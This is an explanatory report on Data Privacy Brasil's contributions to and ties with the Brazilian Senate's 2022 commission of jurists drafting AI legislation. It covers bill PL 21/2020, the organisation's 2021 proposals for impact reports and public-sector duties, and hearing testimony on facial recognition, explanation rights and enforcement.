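# Data Privacy Brasil's 2022 contribution to the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on AI

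## What did Data Privacy Brasil submit to the Senate's AI commission?

Data Privacy Brasil is a Brazilian organisation that teaches, does research and campaigns on data protection and digital rights. In 2022 a commission of jurists drafted a law on artificial intelligence (AI) for the Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress, and invited written contributions from the public. The Senate's list of these contributions has no entry by Data Privacy Brasil alone, but it includes the organisation's research association as one member of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights organisations. Three people with ties to Data Privacy Brasil also spoke at the hearings, and the organisation's co-founder Bruno Bioni sat on the commission. Data Privacy Brasil had already published comments on an earlier AI bill in a technical note of September 2021.

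The commission's job was to replace three pending bills with a single text. One mattered far more than the others because the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had already passed it.

### The bill from the Chamber

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 (*projeto de lei*, or bill) in February 2020. Luiza Canziani, the deputy in charge of the text, rewrote it, and the Chamber sent the result to the Senate on 30 September 2021. That version of the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020) has ten articles, most of them lists of aims and values. It is principle-based law, which sets general aims and leaves specific duties and penalties largely open.

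The principles are weakly worded, even compared with similar texts. Non-discrimination amounts to "mitigation of the possibility" of discriminatory, illegal or abusive uses, and the principle on bias consists of recommendations to developers and operators. Transparency comes closest to a right people could invoke. Under this principle, people should be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, who operates the system and, where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights, the general criteria on which it works. Commercial and industrial secrecy limits all these disclosures, and the bill contains no procedure for someone who asks for the information and gets no answer.

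Self-regulation is prominent in the bill. Article 4 lists encouraging codes of conduct and guides to good practice among the foundations of AI development, and a company could point to such a code as an indication that it complied with the law. The same article protects "the freedom of business models" as long as they do not conflict with the bill.

Article 6 mostly restrains the state. Public bodies could make specific rules for AI "only when absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. They would first have to hold a public consultation and carry out a regulatory impact analysis, which is a study of a proposed rule's effects. The bill did not require anyone to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a nearly opposite kind of study that documents the harm a system could do to people's rights and the measures against that harm.

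Liability for damage would rest on fault unless another law provided otherwise. A victim would generally have to show that a developer or operator had done something wrong, not just that the system had caused the damage. The exceptions were that consumers could recover without proving fault, and that public bodies and private providers of public services would be liable for damage caused by their agents.

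Article 8 of the bill left concrete duties for each sector's regulators to write later. They were to "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities" and recognise self-regulatory institutions. The bill itself banned no use of AI, created no central authority and set no fines.

There are reasonable arguments for a law of this kind. Regulators of banks or hospitals know their own fields, and other statutes already apply to much of what AI systems do, including the consumer code and the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. Abranet, an association of internet companies, asked the commission to avoid duplicating such laws. Most private-sector contributions praised the principle-based approach, according to the Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a digest by the Senate's legislative consultants. Individual contributors were divided, and several academic and civil-society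 contributors disagreed with the approach. A research centre at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas objected that the text neither set out responsibilities clearly nor fixed penalties, and a group at Mackenzie university found no indication of which bodies could enforce it.

The critics could draw on two other models, risk-based and rights-based regulation. Under risk-based regulation, the duties of those who build or use a system grow with the harm it could do, and the most harmful systems can be banned. PL 21/2020 has a clause on "risk-based management", but it uses risk mainly to determine how far the government may intervene, and officials must weigh that risk against the system's benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI. Even for high-risk systems, the clause only lets the government request information about security measures. Rights-based regulation gives the people affected by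 a system rights they can enforce, whatever its level of risk. A law can combine the two models, as the commission later set out to do.

The other two bills began in the Senate. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an article on a regional news site, attributes PL 5.051/2019 to Senator Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 to Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. The Chamber had not voted on either bill, and the debate before the commission was mainly about PL 21/2020.

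### The commission and its calendar

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the advisory commission on 17 February 2022. The Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) describes its mandate as helping to prepare a substitute, a single text that senators could take up in place of the three bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, who taught civil law at the University of Brasília and at IDP, a law school in the capital, was rapporteur, the member in charge of the report. One of the eighteen members, Danilo Doneda, died before the work was finished, and the commission dedicated its report to him.

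The commission held eleven formal meetings, the first on 30 March and the last on 6 December (Senado Federal, 2022). Four of them, on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May, were public hearings. More than fifty speakers appeared on twelve panels, which lasted over thirty hours. The panels followed a work plan that started with the definition of AI, moved on to risks and rights, and ended with liability and enforcement. The plan included the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Most speakers who discussed the structure of the future law wanted concrete provisions and not just a declaration of principles, though some preferred a general text and others asked for more time.

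On 18 May the commission reviewed the hearings and divided its drafting among five subgroups: concepts and principles; rights and governance rules; risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment; measures to encourage innovation; and supervision. It held an international seminar on 9 and 10 June. The commission originally had 120 days from its first meeting, but on 14 July Pacheco, the Senate's president, extended the term by another 120 days, to 7 December. The members unanimously approved their report on 1 December and delivered it to Pacheco on 6 December, with a draft law. In 2023 Pacheco filed a bill based on that draft, PL 2338/2023.

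The call for written contributions ran alongside the hearings. The only closing date in the final report is 10 June 2022, but the commission must have either extended it or not applied it strictly. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) emailed its paper on 30 June, and the consultants still listed and quoted it. Lateness alone would therefore not explain why an organisation that submitted a paper by the end of June is missing from the list.

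### Two institutions with one name

In 2022 "Data Privacy Brasil" could mean either a school or a research association. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) gives a short history of both. The school, founded in 2018, offered practical training in privacy and data protection. The Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa was a non-profit, non-partisan association that researched data protection and other fundamental rights from the standpoint of social justice and unequal power. The two joined in 2023 to form one organisation, whose work includes courses, certification, consultancy and public-interest research. Its directors in 2025 were Bioni, Mariana Rielli and Rafael Zanatta.

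This corporate history matters mainly because the Senate's papers use different names. The association appears under its full name in some places, the school in another, and the abbreviation "Data Privacy BR" in a third. A training business and a campaigning association may well want the same law, but a mention of one does not necessarily commit the other.

### What the Senate listed

The commission asked the Senate's legislative consultants to consolidate the papers it had received and sort them by type of contributor. Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, who signed the resulting note as legislative consultant, was also a member of the commission, so at least one member had handled all the papers.

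The number of documents is 102 in the note's text and in the commission's final report, but the numbered list attached to the note runs to 103. The consultants marked three entries as duplicates of others and a fourth as a partial duplicate. Some bodies also sent more than one paper, and entry 2 is a collection with twenty numbered sub-entries, so neither figure is a count of separate contributors. No entry has Data Privacy Brasil, the school or the association as its sole author, either in the original list or in the version annexed to the final report.

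The association's full name, Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa, does appear in entry 14, which belongs to CDR. It is one of 51 organisations that the consultants listed there in brackets. CDR also gave its membership as 51 when it wrote to the commission, so the list looks like CDR's members rather than the people or groups who signed or drafted a particular paper. CDR appears again at entries 23, 89 and 92, without a list of members.

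The paper that CDR emailed on 30 June matches passages that the final report quotes as contribution 92. Cynthia Picolo sent it on behalf of the "undersigned" organisations and copied in a colleague at IP.rec, a research institute in Recife. Picolo is a director of LAPIN, an internet public-policy laboratory that is also a member of the coalition. Data Privacy Brasil's membership makes it fair to associate the organisation with the coalition's position, but does not show that its staff wrote any given paragraph. If anything, the covering email suggests that other members handled the paper.

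Coalition members could also contribute separately. At least eight of the 51 organisations have their own entries: Instituto Igarapé, Instituto Alana, IP.rec, IRIS, ITS-Rio, the consumer institute IDEC, LAPIN and Coding Rights. Data Privacy Brasil could have done the same. Its people may have thought the coalition's paper and their own appearances at the hearings were enough, or Bioni's seat may have made a formal submission awkward, but both explanations are guesses.

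Data Privacy Brasil also appears in entry 77, the contribution of Brasscom, a trade association of technology companies. The consultants list Brasscom's members in brackets, starting with Accenture and including Amazon, Apple, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft. "Data PRivacy BR" appears later in the list, between Zoom and Harvard Business School (the final report corrects the capital letter). Most of the neighbouring names are universities and other teaching institutions, which suggests that this one refers to the school rather than the research association, but the list doesn't confirm it.

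Either way, entry 77 is poor evidence of what Data Privacy Brasil wanted. Brasscom (2022) submitted its paper in its own name, signed by its executive president, Sergio Paulo Gallindo. It argued that liability should depend on fault, that Brazil should not set up a central AI regulator, and that self-regulation should cover most situations, with state commands only where strictly necessary. CDR saw "serious risks" in a general rule of fault-based liability. If a member's name in brackets were enough to attribute a position, Data Privacy Brasil would have been on both sides of that dispute. The coalition's paper is the better guide because it fits what Data Privacy Brasil published under its own name in 2021, while Brasscom's does not.

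Neither the Senate's list nor a web search of Data Privacy Brasil's own site shows a separate written submission from 2022. The search is weaker evidence than the list because it can miss a page. The organisation could still have sent something informally, such as a memo to a member of the commission, which the list would not include.

The organisation has made submissions of that type at other times. In September 2025 it sent a special committee of the Chamber a long document on PL 2338/2023 that sets the current wording of each provision beside a proposed amendment and the reasons for it. Anyone searching for Data Privacy Brasil's "contribution" on AI is likely to find that document first, but it came later and concerns the bill that grew out of the commission's draft, rather than the bills the commission had been asked to replace.

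### The speakers and the commissioner

The hearings are better documented. Cueva's closing address, the Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), lists the speakers on every panel and gives Data Privacy Brasil as an affiliation for three of them. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes spoke on 29 April on the panel about degrees of risk, unacceptable risks and the precautionary principle. Renato Leite Monteiro spoke on 12 May about transparency, explanation and the right to human intervention. Rafael Zanatta spoke on 13 May about enforcement and the debate over a regulator.

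Three of the about fifty speakers had ties to Data Privacy Brasil, compared with two each for IP.rec and ITS-Rio, which were also active in the debate. But the three spoke in different capacities. The final report describes Gomes as a teacher at the Data Privacy Brasil school and lists only Zanatta for the research association, which belonged to CDR. Monteiro's listed affiliations are Data Privacy Brasil and Twitter, which had its own interest in the outcome as a named member of three industry groups that sent papers to the commission. Zanatta's testimony is therefore the safest of the three to treat as the association's view.

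Bioni, by contrast, was one of the commission's eighteen members, so he heard the evidence, helped write the draft and had a vote on it. He also coordinated the subgroup on risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment, and so led the first drafting on two of the questions that mattered most to anyone who wanted more than principles. Nothing in the final report suggests that he represented Data Privacy Brasil. It lists him by name without an employer, as it does every member except the chair and the rapporteur.

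Bioni's work on the commission was not completely separate from the organisation, however. A footnote to the list of subgroups in the final report records his thanks to Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes for research assistance, and identifies both as researchers at the Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa. The association's staff therefore contributed to the commission's work, but by supporting one member's drafting rather than through a paper that the public could read and answer. IDP had similar ties to the commission. The rapporteur taught there, and two of the invited speakers, Tainá Aguiar Junquilho and Bianca Kremer, had it among their affiliations. Such overlaps were probably unavoidable in a commission of experts, because fairly few lawyers in Brazil specialise in data protection.

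## What did Data Privacy Brasil want changed in PL 21/2020?

Data Privacy Brasil wanted PL 21/2020 to back its principles with binding duties. The main ones were a compulsory impact report for high-risk AI systems and stricter rules for public bodies. Data Privacy Brasil argued for these changes in its technical note of September 2021, which ends with a long table of proposed wording. The school and the research association, which share the name Data Privacy Brasil, submitted the note together.

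The note predates the commission by five months. It was written for the Chamber's science and technology committee, where Bioni had spoken at a hearing, and it comments on the sixteen-article bill Bismarck introduced. The Chamber rewrote the bill before passing it, so the commission worked from a different text.

### What the Chamber changed

Deputies approved Canziani's version by 413 votes to 15 on 29 September 2021, according to *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021), a bulletin from the law firm TozziniFreire. The session summary from the Câmara dos Deputados (2021) also records a motion to take the bill off the agenda, which evidently failed. Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* reports that Canziani told the plenary the text drew on the best international experience in regulating AI.

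Data Privacy Brasil reprinted the original articles beside its own proposals. The table below compares those articles with the final Portuguese text from the Câmara dos Deputados (2023).

| Subject | Original bill | Text the Chamber passed |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory, illegal or abusive uses | "Impossibility" of such uses | "Mitigation of the possibility" of such uses |
| Rights of people affected | One article with three rights to information, another on defending them in court | No separate articles; a transparency principle covers some of the same information |
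| Duties of developers and operators | One article, including risk assessment before deployment and shutdown if human control is lost | No separate article |
| AI impact report | A definition, and a power for public authorities to ask for publication | Nothing |
| Prevention of harm | A security principle only | A principle of "safety and prevention", subject to economic viability |
| Public sector | Five articles | General guidelines, mostly on promoting AI |

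A few of the Chamber's changes matched what Data Privacy Brasil had asked for. The Chamber added fundamental rights to the law's foundations and to the principle of human-centredness, and it added a diluted form of prevention. These changes don't show that deputies were following the note, since prevention was already a principle of the LGPD. Neither version of the bill includes precaution or informational self-determination, two of the main additions the organisation proposed.

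Most of the Chamber's other changes went against Data Privacy Brasil's position. The organisation had kept the word "impossibility" in the principle on discrimination and suggested no changes to the articles about rights and access to the courts. It was apparently content with those articles, which the Chamber then removed. The note therefore understates how far the organisation was from the bill that reached the Senate. Others noticed the loss too. IRIS's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a research institute's paper for the commission, includes the objection that restrictions on the transparency principle could make it hard to obtain information about AI systems.

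### Why principles were not enough

Data Privacy Brasil's main argument starts with soft law, meaning ethical frameworks, technical standards and codes of conduct that are not formally binding. Most governments had started with such instruments. Data Privacy Brasil thought they wrongly assumed that risks fall on individuals who can protect themselves by making good choices in a free market. If the harm is systemic, individual choice does little to prevent it. It added that earlier debates on internet regulation had already exposed this weakness. Its more important objection was that nobody can compel a company or a ministry to honour a loosely worded principle, and nobody is responsible for checking whether they do.

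Unlike a code of ethics, a statute can impose legal duties and attach consequences to them. Data Privacy Brasil called the approach of PL 21/2020 "insufficiently normative and excessively principle-based". On this view, the bill made too little use of the power to impose such duties and consequences.

Data Privacy Brasil asked for a mixture of principles and command-and-control regulation, in which the state spells out what is allowed and punishes breaches. It accepted that command-and-control regulation had also proved insufficient. It thought principles were especially useful for AI because of the black-box problem: people may know a system's inputs and outputs without being able to find out how one led to the other. Some governance tools will not fully work on such a system, but principles can guide developers and give civil society something to invoke until regulators have enough experience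 to write more specific duties.

That concession brings the organisation closer to the bill's defenders than its criticism suggests. If specific duties should wait for experience, a deputy could reasonably say that a general law was the right place to start. The best answer is that developers can meet some duties without being able to explain every output. They can document what a system is for, what data it uses and whom it might harm, and let outsiders examine the document. Most of the binding duties in the note are procedural ones like these.

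### Rights in the foundations and aims

The proposed article on the law's foundations starts with informational self-determination, a person's control over information about them, followed by privacy, human rights and equality. Innovation and free enterprise, which headed the original list, move to the end. The new order probably has little legal force, but adding a foundation could matter because Data Privacy Brasil understood foundations as values that shape how courts and officials read every other provision.

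Data Privacy Brasil wanted informational self-determination added partly for consistency, since it was already a foundation of the LGPD. Another reason came from a 2020 case in which the Supreme Court granted an interim order against an emergency measure on sharing telephone customers' data with IBGE, the national statistics institute. Data Privacy Brasil quoted Justice Gilmar Mendes's vote, which described data protection as a right to governance, transparency and review of data processing, and not just the defence of a private space. On that view, people can object to how a system uses information about them even if nobody has exposed a secret. The organisation acknowledged that many uses of AI involve no personal data, and this foundation would add less in those cases.

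Data Privacy Brasil argued that the articles on aims and interpretation needed a similar correction. The original bill required the law to be interpreted in light of innovation, competitiveness, growth, and human and social development. Data Privacy Brasil proposed adding respect for fundamental rights and free competition. It found the law's stated aims "excessively economic" and proposed new ones, including consumer protection, public awareness of AI and human-centred use.

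Free enterprise and competition were already among the bill's foundations, but Data Privacy Brasil wanted the law to promote them as aims as well. It argued for competition on economic grounds, saying that companies with large amounts of data have a reason to restrict access to it, which strengthens their market power and keeps new developers out.

### Precaution and prevention

Data Privacy Brasil proposed precaution and prevention as separate principles because they apply to different decisions. Precaution applies to deciding whether to use a system at all when its dangers are uncertain, and prevention applies to the measures still needed after someone decides to use it.

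For example, the precautionary principle would require a railway operator to study the possible harm from facial recognition before installing the cameras in a station, and the people likely to be affected would have a say in whether the benefits justified the risk. If they did, the principle of prevention would require the operator to keep testing and auditing the system for faults for as long as the cameras were running.

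The note describes precaution as a sliding scale. As an uncertain risk becomes a threat to fundamental rights, developers and operators lose discretion and must adopt more safeguards. In the most serious cases, using AI is no longer legitimate.

Data Privacy Brasil acknowledged that precaution has more than eleven meanings and no settled legal one. It chose the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It also had a domestic precedent in Brazil's national AI strategy, which the government adopted in April 2021. The strategy called for precaution to guide accountability and for an analysis to identify high-risk applications.

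But the Rio Declaration is addressed to states protecting the environment, while the proposed principle is addressed to anyone who develops or operates AI. The principle requires prior analysis "through public deliberations and decision-making processes" and sets no risk threshold, so read literally it could cover a shop's stock-control software. It also doesn't specify who would decide that a use had lost its legitimacy, and the table contains no list of banned systems.

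### The impact report

The organisation wanted to make precaution a duty, mainly through the impact report. Bismarck's bill already included such a report, which described a system's life cycle and the measures for managing its risks. The bill required developers and operators to assess a system's aims, benefits and risks before deployment, but not to do so through a report. Public authorities could request publication of a report if they justified the need.

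Data Privacy Brasil had been working on such assessments for some time. Bioni, Zanatta and colleagues (2020), in *Contribuição da Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa à Consulta Pública*, replied to the government's consultation on the national AI strategy, focusing mainly on these assessments and on discrimination by automated systems. They dealt with precaution and impact reports together, and they were having two Belgian policy papers on data protection assessments translated. The 2021 note takes its definition of impact assessment from this work, including that the result should inform decisions on an initiative's design and continuation. The bill was introduced two months before the 2020 contribution, so the organisation can't have been the source of the report in Bismarck's text and was trying to make an existing clause work.

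The clause needed a minimum procedure, it argued, because of what had happened with the LGPD. That law had created a report on data protection risks without settling enough of the procedure, which left organisations legally uncertain and made the tool harder to put into practice. The proposed definition therefore lists what an AI impact report must contain:

- how the system works, its objectives and the techniques it uses;
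- the categories of personal data involved and where the data come from;
- the method of risk analysis;
- the participation of interested parties, and any internal review and audit;
- the safeguards against risks to fundamental rights and the exercise of citizenship.

The report would be required before any high-risk system is deployed. It would have to cover more than privacy, because AI can also affect freedom of religion, association and expression.

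Data Privacy Brasil wanted the report to be published, and wanted affected people to help prepare it, so that it would not become an internal formality. It acknowledged that trade secrets often protect AI systems, but pointed to the public interest in systems that could disrupt elections or reproduce discrimination. It cited a 2021 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, which examined more than 40 policies from 20 national and local governments and treated public participation as one of six conditions for effective accountability. Canada provided a working example, with federal departments assessing a system at the design stage and again before use, and publishing the result.

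These precedents all concern the public sector. They are good evidence that a ministry can carry out and publish an assessment, but they show less about whether a private company with competitors and trade secrets could do the same. Data Privacy Brasil did not discuss this difference.

The proposed wording is also weaker than the explanation beside it. The bill defined interested parties as everyone involved in or affected by a system, directly or indirectly. The explanation calls for all of them to help build the report, but the proposed duty on developers omits this. A separate principle calls for affected groups to take part or be consulted, and the report must cover participation, but a company could perhaps comply by recording that there had been very little. It is also unclear whether every report must be published. The new definition calls the report a "public" document, but another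 article still leaves authorities to request publication case by case, except from public bodies. The table does not define "high risk" and only suggests, as one possibility, a classification like the one in the European Union's proposed AI regulation.

### Stricter duties for public bodies

The bill let public bodies develop and operate AI under the same rules as private companies. Data Privacy Brasil welcomed their inclusion but wanted a separate chapter for them, as in the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet law of 2014. People can't easily refuse to deal with the state, particularly when they need health care, education or social benefits, so their consent is a poor safeguard. The Constitution also requires public administration to act openly. The organisation considered that a system citizens could not understand and auditors could not examine conflicted with that requirement.

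Under the proposed chapter, a public body would have to publish an impact report for every AI system it planned to use, whatever the level of risk. It would also have to train its staff, explain automated decisions to the people concerned and set up audits. The organisation asked for openness even where the risk was low so that the public could check whether a system was delivering the promised gains. Other clauses deal with the quality of training data, checks for bias and digital inclusion.

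Data Privacy Brasil wanted the state to consult interested parties before buying an AI system. The proposed wording extends this to every AI application a public body adopts, including those it builds itself. This is among the clearest duties in the table, but it could also be among the most expensive because it has no exception for minor or urgent uses.

The explanatory part of the note also states that business secrecy "cannot be a barrier to transparency and audit" once a public body has adopted a system, but the table contains no such clause. Its general principle of transparency still protects commercial and industrial secrets, and the new chapter requires audits without settling whether they override secrecy. If deputies had copied the table word for word, a supplier could still have cited secrecy when an auditor asked to see how its system worked.

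### Enforcement without penalties

The table contains surprisingly little on enforcement, given that weak enforcement was the organisation's main complaint. It includes no fines or other penalties. A new article leaves implementation to the existing regulators, acting in coordination, and the original article on defending rights in court is unchanged.

Data Privacy Brasil recommended a council with members from government, business, civil society and academia. Its models included CGI.br, which steers internet governance in Brazil, and the data protection authority's advisory council. Such a council could bring in knowledge from different sectors and keep their regulators from working in isolation. The organisation acknowledged, however, that such councils usually have no binding powers. It left the design open, and no article in the table creates the council. A footnote quotes a commentator,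 Ivo Correa, who warned against an all-powerful AI authority and preferred to strengthen each sector's regulator.

The proposals would still have made the bill easier to enforce, because it is easier to prove in court that a compulsory report is missing than that a company has failed to be "human-centred". But someone would have had to bring the case, and the table sets no penalty for the missing report.

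### The objection about innovation

Many people in the field thought Congress was moving too fast. At a Chamber hearing on 8 July 2021, researchers and AI organisations urged caution in regulating the sector, according to ABES, an association of software companies. Detailed rules can become outdated as a technology changes, and the cost of complying with them falls most heavily on small companies, which have no legal departments.

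Data Privacy Brasil replied that regulation based on fundamental rights is no barrier to innovation, because real innovation "improves the living conditions of everyone involved" and does more than bring economic gains. This is a weak answer to the objection. It defines innovation to exclude harmful products, but doesn't address useful products that are delayed or never released because their developers can't afford the paperwork. The note doesn't estimate the cost of an impact report or propose a lighter procedure for small firms.

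The organisation made better arguments elsewhere in the note. Private developers would need a report only for high-risk systems, so most ordinary software should be exempt. Experience with the LGPD suggests that vague obligations also burden companies, which must guess what compliance involves. Competition rules could help the newcomers that critics of regulation want to protect. But a small developer reading the proposed wording in 2021 could not have told whether its product counted as high-risk, so it would have faced some of the same guesswork.

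## What did the commission hear from Data Privacy Brasil and its coalition in 2022?

The commission heard three people with ties to Data Privacy Brasil, but only Rafael Zanatta clearly spoke for the organisation. He argued that AI needed more than principles and self-regulation, and that which body regulated it mattered less than who could take part in enforcement. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes asked for mandatory impact assessments, and Renato Leite Monteiro defended a right to have automated decisions explained. Speakers from other CDR organisations went further on some points, particularly police use of facial recognition.

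Zanatta, who directed the research association with Bioni, told the commission that the association had 25 researchers. Gomes taught at the school and was a doctoral student at the University of São Paulo (USP). She made her recommendations in the first person. Monteiro, a founder of Data Privacy Brasil and Twitter's head of privacy, said that much of his talk came from his doctoral research.

### Assessing risk before release

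Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the verbatim record of 29 April, shows that Gomes spent most of her time on impact assessment. She objected that the pending bills mentioned managing or mitigating risk without setting out a procedure. She also objected to the word "mitigation" because it could mean dealing with harm after a system was on the market. She wanted developers to assess a system while building it, so that they could avoid the harm.

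Gomes warned that some companies treat such assessments as a checklist to show they comply with the law. She argued that an assessment should instead start from the rights in the Constitution and from ethical principles like those of the OECD and Unesco, and consider groups as well as individuals. She saw no need to choose between risks and rights, because the result depends on how people interpret and apply the method. In her proposal, though, rights mainly determine what the assessor looks for. Anyone the system harms would need a further provision to make a claim.

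Ana Frazão, the commission member chairing the panel, asked which risks were unacceptable and how precaution could work when nobody can predict the harm. Another member, Filipe Medon, asked about the European Commission's proposal to sort AI uses into four levels of risk. Gomes replied that three, four or five levels could all work if the classification had a technical and scientific basis. She included "unacceptable" among the possible levels but didn't name any use that belonged there. She recommended case studies of AI systems in each sector and agreed that codes of conduct could be a further tool.

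Precaution is needed most when a system has no track record, but case studies work best for established systems such as credit scoring. Gomes acknowledged that risk and uncertainty both involve unknowns, but she did not say what to do if a study is inconclusive. The 2021 technical note was clearer about this, since it would have given developers less discretion as the threat to rights grew.

She also said that scientific evidence would take risk classification out of politics, where people would otherwise settle it through conversation and debate. That is hard to reconcile with the note's demand that affected people take part in such decisions. Two people can agree on how often a facial recognition system makes mistakes and still disagree about whether the police should have it. João Paulo Candia Veiga, a political scientist at USP, called her proposed method "perfect" and in the same reply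 opposed a ban on facial recognition. André Lucas Fernandes of IP.rec, a CDR member, wanted a ban.

That morning, Brasscom's president, Sergio Paulo Gallindo, had argued that Brazil should let the technology mature and regulate only where it proved necessary, as he said advanced countries legislate late to encourage innovation. He called PL 21/2020 a good bill that the commission could improve. He accepted that some activities were serious enough for a law to name, but thought a rigid division into high and low risk would not keep up with the technology.

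Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, answered that liability after the event suits harm to individuals that money can compensate. If the harm is irreparable or affects society as a whole, she said, the law needs requirements that apply beforehand, and sometimes a ban. Gallindo said this was compatible with his view. Hydroelectric and nuclear plants both produce energy, he said, but nobody would regulate them the same way. His concession helps Gomes's argument, because someone has to examine a system before its release to know how it should be regulated.

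### Facial recognition

The European proposal would have banned the police, with exceptions, from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places. Bioni, who was moderating Gallindo's panel, asked the speakers what they thought of such bans. Gallindo, speaking for himself and not for Brasscom, said that continuous monitoring of the whole population was unthinkable, but that a judge could authorise the technology in a criminal investigation.

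Pedro Hartung of Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation and CDR member, replied that a judge's permission would not make an unreliable identification reliable. Crisleine Yamaji, who spoke for the banking federation Febraban, objected to condemning a technology without considering its purpose, and said that banks use biometric identification to fight fraud. Banks' use of it is a good reason to define a ban narrowly, but that reason does not apply to police identifying crowds live.

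Fernandes's test for unacceptable risk was whether anyone could undo the harm or restore the victim's earlier position. If not, that was a sign that the use should not go ahead. He applied the test to autonomous weapons and to facial recognition for public security, since money cannot make up for time spent in prison. The test is useful but too broad to use alone, because a wrong diagnosis can also do irreparable harm, and a hospital may still have good reasons to use AI for diagnosis.

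Veiga argued against a ban on the grounds that cameras carried by military police had coincided with a fall in crime. Fernandes answered that body cameras restrain the officers wearing them, while citywide facial recognition monitors everyone else. Heloisa Estellita, a law professor at Fundação Getúlio Vargas, took a middle position, saying that Brazil should not use a system that fails on black and brown faces but could allow it once it worked. Her condition would address misidentification but not Fernandes's objection to surveillance, which a perfectly accurate system could make worse.

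Bianca Kremer, a law teacher at IDP who also represented the CDR member Coding Rights, returned to the subject on 12 May. She cited a 2019 survey by a network of security observatories that found 90.5% of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were black (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). The figure is alarming, but it does not show how many of the arrests were mistaken or whether the share was different among people arrested by other means.

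None of the three speakers with ties to Data Privacy Brasil discussed facial recognition in an opening statement. Other members of the coalition demanded a ban.

### The right to an explanation

Monteiro spoke on the same panel as Kremer. He argued that a right to explanation already existed in Brazil, and derived it from the LGPD's rules on transparency, non-discrimination and the review of automated decisions, and from constitutional principles such as due process. He defined it as a right to enough intelligible information to understand the logic and criteria of an automated process, which would let people challenge a discriminatory or unlawful result. He distinguished this from publishing source code, which he said would not help most people.

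He thought the difficulty was putting the right into practice. Companies keep parts of their systems secret, most people don't know enough mathematics to follow them, and some machine-learning systems are opaque even to specialists. He proposed transparency duties, impact reports and powers for regulators to obtain information. He also wanted regulators to have more capacity and independence to use those powers. How much a company had to explain would depend on the risk, how opaque the system was and who was receiving the explanation.

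Monteiro spent the most time on trade secrets. He counted 14 references to them in the LGPD and inferred that lawmakers wanted a balance between secrecy and access. Disclosing too much could also help people manipulate a system. The 2021 note was firmer about systems in public use, arguing that business secrecy should not block an audit. The two positions are compatible if the firmer rule applies only to the state, but Monteiro did not draw that distinction. A flexible balance would also have suited Twitter.

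Monteiro's main example was Twitter's software for cropping photographs. In October 2020 users complained that it did not treat everyone equally. The company tested the software, confirmed a small disparity and in May 2021 began to show standard photographs uncropped on phones. He concluded that changing a product can do more good than explaining it. The case also shows how much depended on Twitter's willingness to run the test, publish the result and drop the software.

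Kremer questioned whether some systems should exist. Her example was Projeto Horus, which Microsoft and the Argentine province of Salta began testing in 2015 to predict teenage pregnancy. It used data on more than 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, including their ethnicity, their neighbourhood and whether they had hot water at home. Its promoters promised 86% accuracy, but researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found inflated results and biased data. Brazil still tried the system in Campina Grande in 2019, using data from social programmes.

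Explaining a score to one of these girls would have helped her little, because the developers had decided to look for the causes of pregnancy only among poor girls. An assessment of the kind Gomes proposed might have caught this before the trial. The Brazilian ministry responsible had no information about the system's margins of error when Coding Rights asked for it.

The panel's subject included human review. Monteiro's opening statement treated review as one purpose of an explanation but did not settle whether a human should do it. Medon then asked whether the new law should restore human review, which a veto had kept out of the LGPD. Victor Marcel Pinheiro, another member of the commission, pointed out that some systems make millions of decisions in a very short time, too many for people to check. He also asked whether the right should cover decisions that a system strongly influences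 but a person formally takes.

Pinheiro's second question matters because an organisation could otherwise avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. A right to human review gives people little protection if the reviewer has no time or authority to reach a different answer. Fernandes had warned about this problem on 29 April, when he said that self-regulation could turn people into rubber stamps.

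### Principles without penalties

The coalition's most direct criticism of PL 21/2020 came on 13 May. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for that day, Raquel Lima Saraiva of IP.rec began with the bill's definition of AI, which includes the ability to learn to perceive and interpret the external environment. She asked how AI would perceive and interpret it. She thought the commission should reconsider whether the law needed a definition and, if so, what it should contain.

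Saraiva's larger complaint was that the bill had no sanctions and few clear duties. For example, it did not set out a right to human intervention, although it was supposedly centred on people. She concluded that a supervisory authority would make no sense under such a law because it would have nothing to supervise. She also asked the Senate not to rush the bill as the Chamber had.

Zanatta explained why voluntary ethics were unlikely to fill the gap. He cited Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, who compared AI with medicine. Doctors belong to an established profession with long-standing duties to their patients. AI developers have nothing equivalent, so a code of conduct for them has little to support it. Zanatta added that companies had an interest in turning a debate about law into one about abstract ethics, because this weakened the resulting rules.

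Zanatta wanted the law to commit Brazil to several specific aims. Developers should reduce discrimination caused by negligence or by data that under-represent some groups. They should test systems repeatedly, with people who might be affected taking part, and submit them to independent experts. These aims resemble the 2021 proposals, but Zanatta offered no wording and did not say which systems the duties would cover.

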